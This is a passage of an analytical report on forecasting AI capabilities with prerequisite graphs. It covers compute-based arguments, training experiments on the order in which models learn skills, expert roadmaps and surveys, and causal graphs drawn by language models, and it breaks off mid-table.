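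Trend forecasters can look for bottlenecks among inputs. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined whether shortages of compute, power or data would stop AI companies from growing at the current rate until 2030, and judged that they could probably overcome each one. This kind of analysis is useful, but it would not reveal a missing capability that more of the same inputs can't produce.

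It is hard to tell from past data that a trend is about to break. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it sees no sign of slowing, but it also notes that the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Suppose the horizon starts at 1 hour and will eventually level off at 1,000 hours. After four doubling periods, steady exponential growth would give 16 hours and the S-curve about 15.8, a difference no current test could detect. After ten periods, they would give 1,024 and about 506 hours. A graph could identify the cause of the slowdown in advance if it included the right prerequisite.

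### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, criticises extrapolation but doesn't recommend a graph. He agrees that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do to some extent. For tasks AI can't do at all, he prefers to reason from first principles about what the human brain needs to perform them, how much training data exists and how hard it is to tell good attempts from bad ones.

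Erdil gives several examples of forecasters who assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best where a programmer could write out the rules, shortly before deep learning made that much less important. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do didn't mention programming or mathematics. Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same mistake in 2024. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (20%) by the share of that work worth automating (23%) and by the savings on each task, and got about 0.7% more economic output over ten years. Erdil calls this reasonable for a slightly better language model, but he expects AI to take on many tasks outside that 20%.

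His alternative uses the human brain as a benchmark. He argues that AI could match a person at any cognitive task if it had four things: about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run it, 10²⁴ operations to train it, as much data as a person receives in a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which is the only one of the four still missing for most tasks.

Erdil estimates when researchers will find it by asking how much computation the search will take. He assumes that the answer is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what the field has already used, perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit for evolution. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, researchers will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives them a 16% to 20% chance of finding it by then. Erdil uses 20% and halves it to 10% to allow for errors in the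 model. He then argues that the true figure is well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The calculation depends on the assumption of equal likelihood, which he chose because he saw no easy way to narrow the range.

Erdil's approach also gives a rough order of capabilities without a graph. He expects AI to catch up first where it has plenty of data and where evolution gave humans the least help, so scientific reasoning should come before perception and movement. A graph based on Ng's table would have left out the same capabilities that extrapolation missed, so his examples are as much a warning about graphs as about extrapolation. His examples fit threshold models better, such as GATE, which Erdil helped develop.

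### What would count for each side

Trend forecasters would have a much stronger case if performance on real work followed benchmark performance with a steady lag. OpenAI now publishes enough data to begin checking this. If the 80% horizon on its research tasks starts to double about every four months, the 33-fold gap is mainly a delay. If the horizon keeps growing more slowly than that while the ECI rises by 14 points a year, the ECI is a poor guide to performance on those tasks.

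Evidence would support prerequisite-graph models if someone named a hard prerequisite for a target capability in advance, the target stayed out of reach while effective compute and overall scores kept rising, and the target then arrived soon after the prerequisite. A slowdown alone wouldn't show that these models are right, because slower growth in compute could also cause it.

Threshold models predict that companies with similar effective compute can automate similar tasks. If one company needed a hundred times as much effective compute as another to automate the same task, and the two were equally efficient at everything else, compute could not be the only prerequisite. If two companies automated the same two tasks in opposite orders, neither task could be a strict prerequisite for the other.

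## Whether AI systems learn skills in prerequisite order

Researchers can run a similar test on a small scale by training copies of a model on different mixtures of data and recording when each copy acquires each skill. Cremer and Whittlestone inferred from engineering and cognitive development that capabilities emerge in sequence, and these experiments test that assumption in AI models. The experiments can test only the arrows between skills, not those between research advances.

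### Measuring whether one skill helps another

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) took their idea from an education study, which had found that students learned mathematical and scientific skills fastest in a particular order. The researchers wanted to know whether the same is true of language models. They count a kind of example as a skill if training a model on some examples of that kind makes it better at the rest. Writing questions in Spanish is one such skill, and predicting the text of tax court rulings is another.

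The test for an arrow from skill A to skill B is to train one copy of the model on B alone and another on equal parts of A and B, with the same training budget for each. If the copy trained on both has the lower loss on B, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, the graph gets an arrow. That copy had only half as much training on B, so what it learned from A must have more than made up for the difference. For 20 skills, this takes 20 runs on single skills and 190 on pairs. The shortcut for larger sets is to train briefly on each skill alone and check which other skills improve.

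One of their tests is a logic puzzle made of linked statements, such as "r is 1, y is the opposite of r, b is the opposite of y", in which the model has to give the value of one letter. A model with 125 million parameters, trained equally on the first three letters of the chain, reached the same low loss on the third letter in 35.9% fewer steps than when it was trained on the third letter alone. They found smaller effects in ordinary text. A model that used a quarter of its training budget on writing Spanish questions, and the rest on related tasks in Spanish and English, ended with a 4.1% lower loss on the Spanish questions than a model trained only on those questions.

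Chen and colleagues then built an algorithm that uses the graph to choose training data. It favours skills the model hasn't learned yet and skills that help with those. On the logic puzzles, it made the model about 36 percentage points more accurate than random sampling did. On stance detection (judging whether a text supports or opposes something), it reduced the loss by 13.6% compared with training on that task alone. A model with 3 billion parameters did better after 1 billion extra tokens (word fragments) chosen by the algorithm than after 3 billion drawn evenly from every source.

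These gains are large enough to matter to a company that pays for training, but the corresponding arrows in the graph mark soft prerequisites. The model that practised only on the third letter still learned to find it, though more slowly. This doesn't show that a model could find the third letter without being able to find the first two, because the experiment removed only the practice at those earlier skills. The model has to work out the first two letters on the way to the third, so it may pick up the earlier skills from the harder puzzles.

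An arrow in a prerequisite graph can run against common sense. In a test on adding three-digit numbers, the model learned to predict the ones digit in 32% fewer steps if it also practised the tens digit. An expert drawing the graph by logic would probably have pointed the arrow from ones to tens, because the ones digit of a sum doesn't depend on the tens, and people add the ones first in case they have to carry.

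How much order the method finds depends heavily on how researchers divide the data into skills:

| Dataset | Basis for the division | Share of possible arrows present |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Type of instruction | 97.4% |
| Natural Instructions | Category of task | 42.7% |
| Pile of Law | Source of the text | 3.9% |

A graph without loops can contain at most half of the possible arrows, because each pair of skills can be linked in only one direction. The Alpaca graph has so many arrows that in more than nine out of ten pairs each skill must help the other, so it doesn't imply a learning order. Sampling evenly across the skills reduced the loss on Alpaca by an average of only 0.007 compared with random sampling. In the Pile of Law graph, hardly any skill helps another, so the order makes little difference. Only the Natural Instructions graph is in the middle range where Chen and colleagues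 expect an ordering to be useful, and it may also contain loops.

### Skills that wait their turn

An arrow based on training time doesn't show when a model learns each skill. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked when small neural networks learned each skill. They noticed that some skills start to improve just as others finish improving, and named this the Domino effect.

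Many of their tests use parity tasks, in which the network receives a row of zeros and ones and must determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. In one test, a network learned two unrelated parity tasks, one of them ten times as common in the data as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times, and the network made little progress on it until it had learned the common one.

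Liu and colleagues explain this as competition. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors, and the task that contributes most to the total error largely decides the direction of the adjustment. In simplified form, their Resource model gives skill i this share of the learning:

share = pᵢuᵢ / (Σpⱼuⱼ + N₀)

Here pᵢ is how common the skill is in the data, uᵢ is how much of it the network still has to learn, the sum is over all skills, and N₀ represents wasted effort. Suppose N₀ is zero and one skill is ten times as common as another. At first the rare skill gets 1/11 of the learning, or 9%. Once the network has learned 90% of the common skill, the rare one gets half, and once it has learned all of the common skill, the rare one gets all the learning.

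The Domino model is the extreme case, in which each skill is far more common than the next and nothing is wasted. The network then learns the skills strictly one at a time, and each takes equally long. The skills are independent, and finishing one only frees the network to work on another, but an observer could mistake the sequence for a chain of prerequisites.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained networks to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99% of the time. Ordinary networks learned to square the common number before the rare one. Networks with a separate part for each number, where the two tasks couldn't compete, did not learn them one after the other.

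They also tested skills that do depend on each other. The first task was the parity of positions 1 and 2, the second was the parity of positions 3 and 4, and the third was the parity of all four. A network that has the first two answers can combine them to get the third. The network began to learn the third task right after it finished the others, as a prerequisite graph would predict. But four-position parity is also harder than two-position parity, so competition alone might have caused the delay.

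To find out, they replaced the third task with the parity of positions 5 to 8, which is equally hard but unrelated to the first two tasks. If competition alone explained the timing, the network would have learned the replacement on the same schedule as the original. It learned the replacement much later, so it must have been building on the first two tasks when it learned the original. This is good evidence that a network can use earlier skills to learn a later one. The network still made progress on the replacement without related skills to build on, so the earlier skills are probably soft prerequisites even here.

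Liu and colleagues then simulated larger graphs in which skills have strict prerequisites, either joint or alternative. In one simulated chain, the first skill was the rarest and the last was the most common, yet the network still learned them in chain order. A strict dependency can therefore override the effect of frequency on learning order. In a graph with alternative prerequisites, the skill at the end of the graph was not the last one the network finished learning. Liu and colleagues describe recovering the graph and the frequencies from the learning curves as extremely challenging.

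### Frequency without any dependency

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, show how far frequency can explain the order by itself. Their networks learn several parity tasks, each with its own three positions out of 32. A label on every input identifies the task, and some tasks are much rarer than others. No input belongs to two tasks, and in their mathematical model practice on one does nothing for another. A skill's level after training time t, as a share of full mastery, is

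level = 1 / [1 + (1/s − 1)e^(−cft)]

where s is the small level at which the skill starts, f is its frequency and c is a constant. The level stays near zero for a while, climbs quickly and then flattens out. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long.

After setting the constant using a network that learned a single skill, Nam and colleagues could predict when a two-layer network would begin to acquire each of five skills. A small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, followed the same relationship between frequency and timing. Skills also appeared in sequence as the amount of training data increased. The two-layer network needed about 800 examples of each skill, so it would need 8,000 training examples to learn a skill that makes up 10% of the data and 80,000 to learn one that makes up 1%. Larger networks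 also acquired more skills, usually the common ones first. Even a sequence that appears as companies build bigger models on more data could therefore arise without any skill depending on another.

Suppose a model learns to add, multiply and solve equations, and learning each skill takes six days divided by that skill's share of the training data. The table shows when the model would acquire each skill if the skills were independent, and if it had to master each one before starting the next. It then shows the effect of reversing the shares.

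| Skill | Share of data | Day, if independent | Day, if a strict chain | Reversed share | Day, if independent | Day, if a strict chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 60% | 10 | 10 | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| Multiplying | 30% | 20 | 30 | 30% | 20 | 80 |
| Solving equations | 10% | 60 | 90 | 60% | 10 | 90 |

With the original data, adding comes first and equations last, whether the skills are independent or form a strict chain. The dates differ, but a researcher who didn't know how hard each skill was couldn't tell why multiplying took 30 days instead of 20. Reversing the skills' shares of the data distinguishes the two explanations, because independent skills are then learned in the opposite order, with equations on day 10, while skills in a strict chain keep their order.

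Another way to test whether adding is a prerequisite for multiplying is to replace the addition examples with the same amount of unrelated text. If adding is irrelevant, the model still learns to multiply on day 20. If it's a soft prerequisite, the model learns to multiply later, and if it's a hard one, the model never does. This is difficult to do cleanly with real text, because worked multiplications contain many sums. The model may learn to add from these, so the researcher also has to test whether it can add.

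The order will hold under either explanation as long as companies keep training on similar data, so a forecaster may not care which is right. But an order that comes from frequency would change if a company collected or generated a large amount of data on a rare skill. An official waiting for an earlier skill to appear would then get no warning of the rare one.

### Sudden gains and plateaus as compute grows

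Forecasters rarely have data from within a training run, so they usually compare finished models that companies trained with increasing amounts of compute. Some benchmark scores stay flat for years before they jump. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus in Language Models*, explain this pattern with a hierarchy of skills.

In their theory, a model learns concepts from texts and skills from concepts. It learns a concept when it finds a text in which that concept is the only one it doesn't know. Skills are arranged in levels, and to learn one, the model must have learned all of its prerequisites one level down and at least one of the concepts linked to it.

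Most tasks also require combining skills. Two skills at the same level become linked when enough pairs of their concepts occur together in the training texts and the model has every prerequisite of both. If skill A is linked to B and B to C, the model can also combine A with C. More links form as the model and its dataset grow, and Nayak and Varshney find that the best use of extra compute is to enlarge both at the same rate.

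The sudden gains come from the mathematics of random networks. If the skills at one level have an average of d links each, the share γ that belongs to one large connected group satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−dγ)

The only solution is zero until d reaches 1, and beyond that point γ rises steeply. If a task needs five skills at this level, the model can perform it with a probability of at least γ⁵:

| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the large group | Minimum success rate on a five-skill task |
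|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

Prerequisites delay the higher levels. Suppose that each skill has three prerequisites and that 80% of the skills one level down are in the large group. Two upper skills can be linked only if all six of their prerequisites are in that group, which has a 0.8⁶, or 26%, chance. If 95% are in the group, the chance is 74%. An upper level therefore tends to jump after the level below is nearly complete.

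Plateaus appear when a benchmark draws on skills from widely separated levels. In one example, the skills cluster around three levels, which account for 40%, 40% and 20% of the task. Accuracy rises to about 40% and stalls, rises to about 80% and stalls again, then rises to about 100%. A forecaster could therefore mistake an early plateau for a ceiling.

Nayak and Varshney present a theory with numerical illustrations, and they assume the hierarchy rather than detect it in trained models. The same pattern could appear without prerequisites. If prerequisites were removed from the equations, each level would still jump when its links passed the threshold, and higher levels would still jump later because the theory requires more shared concept pairs to link advanced skills. Stepwise gains on a benchmark are therefore weak evidence for a prerequisite graph.

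Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a graph with no hierarchy of skills. The graph links each piece of text to the skills needed to understand it, and no link connects one skill to another. They measure understanding with multiple-choice questions. In one example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the model has to say who feared violence.

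They start from the observation that when a model and its dataset both grow tenfold, the avoidable part of the model's prediction error falls by roughly half. From this they derive that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Ten thousand skills can form more than 400 trillion combinations of four, probably far too many for any training set to cover, so the model must be able to combine skills it never saw together.

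In Nayak and Varshney's theory, advanced skills lag behind their prerequisites and then arrive abruptly, while in Arora and Goyal's theory, complex skills arrive gradually and only slightly later than simple ones. Either pattern could leave a company that tests for precursors with too little time to respond.

### Training on the parts or on the whole

Both theories allow a model to combine its skills without practising each combination. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that happens under reinforcement learning, which companies now rely on to improve models' reasoning.

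Their tasks involve data structures, the ways programs arrange information. A simple task requires one operation, such as inserting 4 into the list 1, 2, 3 at a given position. A composed task requires a sequence of insertions and deletions, and they score only the final list. They trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter model on simple tasks and another on composed tasks, for the same number of steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

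Training on the simple tasks often improved performance on them but did little for the composed tasks, whereas training on the composed tasks improved both. The gap was widest on tasks that required the model to work through separate branches and merge the results. On these tasks, every version of the model got almost all single operations right, but the version trained on simple tasks soon fell to almost zero accuracy on whole problems as they grew longer. He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on tasks that mixed insertions and deletions.

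A model can have all the component skills and still fail at problems that combine them, partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step problem only about 36% of the time. Composed problems also produce intermediate states that rarely occur in the simple exercises. After several operations, the model may face a list unlike any it practised on, or have to retrieve a result from many steps earlier. A graph that treats the target skill as acquired once all its prerequisites are in place leaves out the ability to combine them.

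The study also distinguishes between an arrow meaning that one skill is necessary for another and an arrow meaning that it must be trained first. Each operation is necessary for the whole, in the sense that a model that always got the first step wrong would fail every problem where that step mattered. He and colleagues show that, if a mistake in the first step always ruins the result, a model's failure rate on first steps can't exceed its failure rate on whole problems. But a company doesn't have to train the operations first, because it can train on whole problems and get both skills from the same run.

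Failure on a component test is good evidence that a model can't do the whole task, provided the component really is part of the task and the test brings out what the model can do. Passing the test is only weak evidence of how soon the model will be able to do the whole task. If a company trains a model on whole tasks from the start, component tests may give no advance warning that the model is about to be able to do them.

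These tasks have exact answers and parts that everyone can agree on. He and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in a small pilot on requests that require calls to software tools. Their composed-task model improved only modestly on problems that needed new skills, such as working in several dimensions, since practice at combining skills doesn't teach the missing ones.

### What the benchmark scores of 4,000 models show

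Controlled experiments cover a handful of models, but Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked for structure in the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The leaderboard combines six benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. They compared six ways underlying abilities, or factors, might explain why some answers tend to be right or wrong together.

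| Structure | Underlying abilities | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Prediction of held-out answers (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| General factor | One for everything | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that acts through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One per benchmark, related to each other | 0.05 | 0.73 |
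| Bifactor | A general ability plus an unrelated extra one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the extra abilities are related | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The correlated bifactor structure fits the correlations most closely, but it predicts new answers much less well, which suggests it is partly fitting noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor structure, which does well on both measures.

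None of the six is a prerequisite graph, and a strong general factor is compatible with several such graphs. Three skills can be present or absent in eight combinations. If they form a strict chain, only four of these can occur: none, the first, the first two, or all three. Models at different points along the chain would then have correlated scores, which would look like a general factor. But three independent skills that all improve with model size would also have correlated scores. To test the chain, a researcher would have to look for models that have a later skill but lack an earlier one. Finding none wouldn't prove the chain, because models trained on similar data would also learn a common skill before a rare one, even if neither depended on the other.

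The general ability rises reliably with model size, which is consistent with threshold models that treat effective compute as the only prerequisite. The benchmark-specific abilities show a less consistent pattern. Model size had no significant effect on the extra ability for following instructions, which depended mostly on how developers had tuned the model. Models tuned to follow instructions scored higher on this ability but lower on the extra ability for a benchmark of "soft" reasoning. This makes it unlikely that all models learn skills in the same order.

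One weakness of the data is that many of the 4,000 entries are variants of a few base models. The benchmarks were also more closely related than any of the structures predicted. Some structures still fitted well after Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions between benchmarks, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to which skill it measures. This is a problem for any graph that uses these benchmarks as nodes.

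### From small networks to frontier models

These experiments range from a network with 50 hidden units to language models with 8 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, but size may not be the main obstacle to applying the results to them. Chen and colleagues report that a graph estimated on a model with 125 million parameters can guide the choice of data for one about ten times as large. Competition between skills and the need for enough examples both follow from the basic way neural networks learn, so they probably occur in frontier models in some form.

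The bigger difficulty is that researchers built the skills into most of these experiments. They knew which parity tasks overlapped and how often each occurred. Nobody has a comparable list for the text used to train a frontier model, and Liu and colleagues write that they don't know how to break language modelling down into skills. Frontier developers also keep changing their data, adding more of whatever they want the next model to do well, so the order in which their models acquire skills will partly reflect those decisions.

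The dependencies in the experiments are also tighter than most of those in a forecaster's graph. The parity of four positions can, by definition, be computed from two smaller parities. It is much less clear whether an AI system must be able to keep track of a long task before it can run an experiment unaided, and the parity results provide little evidence about this. For dependencies of this kind, the experiments make soft prerequisites plausible but give little support to hard ones.

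A single small model that learns the target skill without the supposed prerequisite is enough to refute a hard arrow, but if no small model does, a larger one still might. A frontier company could investigate by training several medium-sized models on different mixtures of data. If skills appeared in the same order for every mixture, and the order held as the models grew, that would be much better evidence than a sequence of release dates.

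## Whether the right prerequisites can be identified in advance

Training experiments can reveal dependencies only between skills that models can already learn. Forecasters also need to identify the prerequisites for capabilities that no system has yet, and they usually ask experts for these. Even if such prerequisites exist, the experts may not know them.

### The 2009 roadmap workshop

In October 2009, thirteen researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a roadmap to human-level AI, the main research goal of everyone there. The organisers wanted a series of milestones along one agreed path, but according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the participants tended to recommend whatever path suited their own research.

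*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes a roadmapping effort from the perspective of its organisers and participants. A technology roadmap usually runs from a known starting point to a desired result, but the group began with neither. They were able to describe the desired result, a system with the full range of human abilities, but each existing approach to AI assumed a different starting point. They therefore arranged seven test scenarios along the course of human development from birth to adulthood.

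| Scenario | What the system has to do | Level of human development |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games, including ones its developers don't know | All levels |
| Preschool | Show roughly the thinking of a young child at play | Lower middle |
| Scenes and stories | Understand what is happening in them | Lower middle to high |
| Reading | Work through school reading books and pass the tests | Middle to high |
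| School | Learn as a pupil does | Middle to high, with more use of tools |
| Coffee | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | High |
| Employment | Learn to do most paid jobs | Highest |

The group drew no routes between the scenarios, and it also decided not to order the 14 areas of competence it listed, such as memory, planning and social interaction. Researchers in robotics and deep learning often assumed that perception and movement should come before language and inference, while researchers who worked with formal logic found the reverse order more natural. Adams and colleagues concluded that any order would favour one camp and harm the collaboration they wanted. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's report from the following days, describes the more basic problem that nobody knew which parts of intelligence were essential, or whether it rested on a few principles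 or on a huge collection of tricks.

Leaving out the order avoided a quarrel but removed the information a forecaster would need most. Still, neither camp's order would have worked well. Deep learning systems learned to recognise images before they could hold a conversation, as the first camp expected. But language models could answer questions about school texts years before any robot could handle unfamiliar objects as well as a small child.

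By 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought that progress in game-playing had called 43.75% of the map into question, and that language models had raised this to over half. They warn that it would be extreme to treat these figures as a realistic measure of progress towards human-level AI. The count is also generous, because the video-game scenario requires a system to learn games that are new to its developers, whereas AlphaStar, one of the programs they cite, played only StarCraft II.

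The coffee scenario has a much clearer test. A robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house. Once the householder invites it in, it has to find the kitchen and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. People would have little trouble agreeing that a robot had passed, even if they disagreed about whether it was generally intelligent.

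### Checking the 2021 canary map

Cremer and Whittlestone's three canaries are harder to check because each is defined in only a sentence or two, with no test. Whether today's systems have a canary capability often depends on whether one reads its definition loosely, considering only what a system can do, or strictly, considering also how it does it.

The first canary is representations whose parts a system can label and reuse. One could test for it by giving made-up names to the quantities in a problem and checking whether a model still solves the problem. Language models pass simple versions of this test, and even the small model in Chen and colleagues' logic puzzles learned to work out which value belonged to which letter. But the skill can be fragile, as He and colleagues' long branching problems showed.

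Cremer and Whittlestone also require the network's internal representations to be discrete and disentangled. A neural network usually spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts, so today's models arguably lack the canary on this strict reading.

Cremer and Whittlestone expected the canary capability to support grammar and mathematical reasoning, among other things. GPT-3 was writing grammatical English in 2020, before their article appeared. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. This history fits the map on the loose reading of the canary, because models then had the capability at about the same time as grammar and before advanced mathematics. On the strict reading, models acquired both skills without it,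 so it was not a hard prerequisite for either.

An AI agent that writes notes to a file and later corrects them has a form of flexible memory, the second canary. A stricter reading requires the model itself to absorb new knowledge without losing the old. *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by training a 135-million-parameter model on five stages of artificial texts, based on what children learn up to about the age of ten. After the first stage, the model scored 4.16 out of 5 on instructions from that stage. After training on the other four in order, it scored 3.73 on the same stage. A model trained on all five stages shuffled together also scored 4.16, so the drop came from learning in sequence. Frontier models are far larger and may forget less.

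Cremer and Whittlestone expected flexible memory to lead to milestones including continual learning and analogical reasoning. The link to continual learning is nearly true by definition, because a system that can update its stored knowledge whenever new information arrives is already learning continually. The link to analogical reasoning is a more substantive claim. Language models can complete many analogies even though their parameters stay fixed after training, so flexible memory in the strict sense isn't necessary for at least the simpler kinds of analogical reasoning.

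A researcher could test for the third canary, positing unobservables such as intentions, by showing a model a film of someone reaching behind a screen and asking what the person wants. Language models can discuss intentions easily, but people had already described intentions in the training text. The canary's definition leaves unclear whether a system has to form such concepts by itself.

On the map, positing unobservables matters for causal reasoning. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) found that language models often recognise that two things are causally related but get the direction wrong or miss an intermediate step. This would be consistent with models being able to posit unobservables while their causal reasoning is still incomplete. However, Cremer and Whittlestone define causal reasoning as detecting causal relations in data,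 and the models in this study were given only names and descriptions.

The results for the clearest cases are:

| Canary | Milestone expected to depend on it | Order on a loose reading | Order on a strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable representations | Grammar | About the same time | Grammar came first |
| Reusable representations | Mathematical reasoning | Canary came first | Mathematics came first |
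| Flexible memory | Analogical reasoning | About the same time | Simple analogies came first |
| Flexible memory | Continual learning | Too close in meaning to separate | Neither has clearly arrived |
| Positing unobservables | Causal reasoning | Canary probably came first | Can't be settled |

Almost all of the map holds on the loose reading, but several of its arrows fail on the strict one. The vagueness is a problem for early warning whichever reading is right, because an official who had watched for the first canary since 2021 could not have said whether or when it had arrived.

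### The order of milestones in expert surveys

Surveys avoid some of this vagueness by asking about achievements that are easier to recognise. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, report the views of researchers at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the four milestones:

- passing an online third-grade test
- passing a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation
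- producing science that would win a Nobel Prize
- becoming superhuman

The respondents disagreed strongly about the order as well as the dates, so one can't treat the group as having made a single prediction. But each respondent's order can be compared with what happened by means of a rank correlation. For *n* milestones, the usual formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a milestone's expected and actual position. The result is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four milestones, it simplifies to ρ = 1 − Σd²/10.

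Suppose that a respondent expected the milestones in the order listed. Language models now pass tests far above third-grade level, and people often mistake them for humans in short conversations. AI that surpasses people at everything has not arrived. The Nobel milestone is harder to place. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold2, a 2020 system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If its predictions count as AI producing prize-winning science, this milestone came before the Turing test:

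| Milestone | Expected position | Actual position | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade test | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Turing test | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Nobel-level science | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Superhuman AI | 4 | 4 (not yet reached) | 0 |

The correlation is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. If the AI has to do the science itself, the Nobel milestone may not have been reached yet, and the respondent has made no mistake so far.

A correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence when there are only four milestones, because 4 of the 24 possible orders score at least that well, and a random guess would do so one time in six. Superhuman AI also comes last almost by definition, since a system better than people at everything could do the rest too. If everyone puts it last, six orders remain, and half of them score 0.8 or more. A list of ten separate milestones, with over 3.6 million possible orders, would be a much better test.

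Even a perfect score would not show that respondents knew the prerequisites, because they could have ranked the milestones by difficulty without knowing how one leads to another. Their views about the route to human-level AI were less accurate. According to AI Impacts, a strong majority thought that integrative designs were more likely to contribute critically to human-level AI than narrow technical approaches. Much of the progress since then has come from making neural networks larger and training them on more data, although today's agents combine such networks with other software.

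### Graphs drawn by language models

A graph of 1,300 skills has about 845,000 pairs to check, far too many for a panel of experts. Kalyan and colleagues used a language model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, to draw the graph for their five stages. They took more than 1,300 detailed skills from an American early childhood framework and the Cambridge primary school curriculum. They then gave the model descriptions of two skills at a time and asked whether either logically required the other.

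In response to a second prompt, the model rated the strength of each link from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that a child could often develop the later skill independently of the earlier one, a 3 that the earlier skill often came first but wasn't strictly necessary, and a 5 that it was essential. The prompt described each pair as a known prerequisite link, and the scale had no zero, so the model could give a mistaken link a low rating but couldn't remove it.

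As a check, Kalyan and colleagues counted links between stages. Most ran from earlier stages to later ones, as one would hope, but a small share ran backwards, including one from an English skill in stage 2 to a science skill in stage 1, which they call an error. This check can't detect a wrong link that runs forwards. If wrong links between stages are equally likely to run in either direction, the graph contains about as many undetected wrong links between stages as detected ones.

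The graph helped explain which skills the small model forgot. It forgot the most about physical development and digital literacy, which had the fewest links to later skills. But a skill with few links probably also gets little practice in later stages, so the links may reflect overlap in content. The test scores give little support for hard prerequisites between stages. On instructions from the last stage, a model trained only on that stage scored 3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for a model trained on all five stages in order and 3.46 for one trained on the same texts in shuffled order. The earlier stages helped a little when they came first, but the model could do without them. It may still have needed the basics they taught, if the last stage's texts covered them again.

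Kumar and colleagues used six published causal graphs, on subjects ranging from medicine to coal gasification, as an answer key. They asked 12 openly available models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, whether one variable in a graph directly caused another. With five styles of prompt, this came to about 2.5 million questions.

The models drew far too many arrows. On the largest graph, which has 186 variables, fewer than 2% of the arrows they drew were in the published version, and they missed more than half of the published arrows. Larger models did better on five of the six graphs, but not on this one. The best results came from a graph with only seven variables, which may have been in the training data of five of the models.

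Some mistakes were more common than others:

| Relationship in the published graph | How often models wrongly claimed that A directly causes B |
|---|---|
| A causes B only through another variable | 40.0% |
| B directly causes A | 36.0% |
| Any other pair without a direct arrow from A to B | 28.2% |

The first mistake adds a shortcut to the prerequisite graph. If all the arrows mark joint prerequisites, the shortcut leaves the order unchanged, but it gives A another outgoing arrow, which makes A look more like a canary. The second mistake reverses the order of two capabilities.

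A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. These models reported at least 80% confidence in 81% of their false claims about indirect causes and 85% of their false claims about reversed causes. Among the larger models, there was a 45% chance that a correct answer was stated with more confidence than an incorrect one, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

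Kumar and colleagues got better results by asking each question with all five prompts and using the share of matching answers as the measure of confidence. A correct answer received a higher confidence score than an incorrect one 77% of the time. Keeping only arrows with at least 80% agreement between prompts removed 45% of the arrows from the larger models' graphs and raised the share that were correct from 25% to 33%. With only six graphs, the advantage over the other measures of confidence was not statistically significant.

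Experts drew the published graphs, so some of the "false" arrows may be reasonable links that the experts left out. The models are also smaller than today's frontier systems. Still, the test was easier in one respect than drawing a graph of future AI, because people already understood the subjects. Kumar and colleagues recommend treating a model's answers as suggestions that need outside checking, but no such check is possible for capabilities that don't exist yet.

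### Agreement between graphs

Without a correct graph to compare with, researchers can at least ask whether people working separately draw the same one. Suppose that two experts map four capabilities:

```
Expert 1:   A ──> B ──> C ──> D

Expert 2:   A ──> B <── C ──> D
            │                 ^
            └─────────────────┘
```

There are 12 possible arrows, since each capability could point to any of the other three. Several measures of agreement are possible:

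| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
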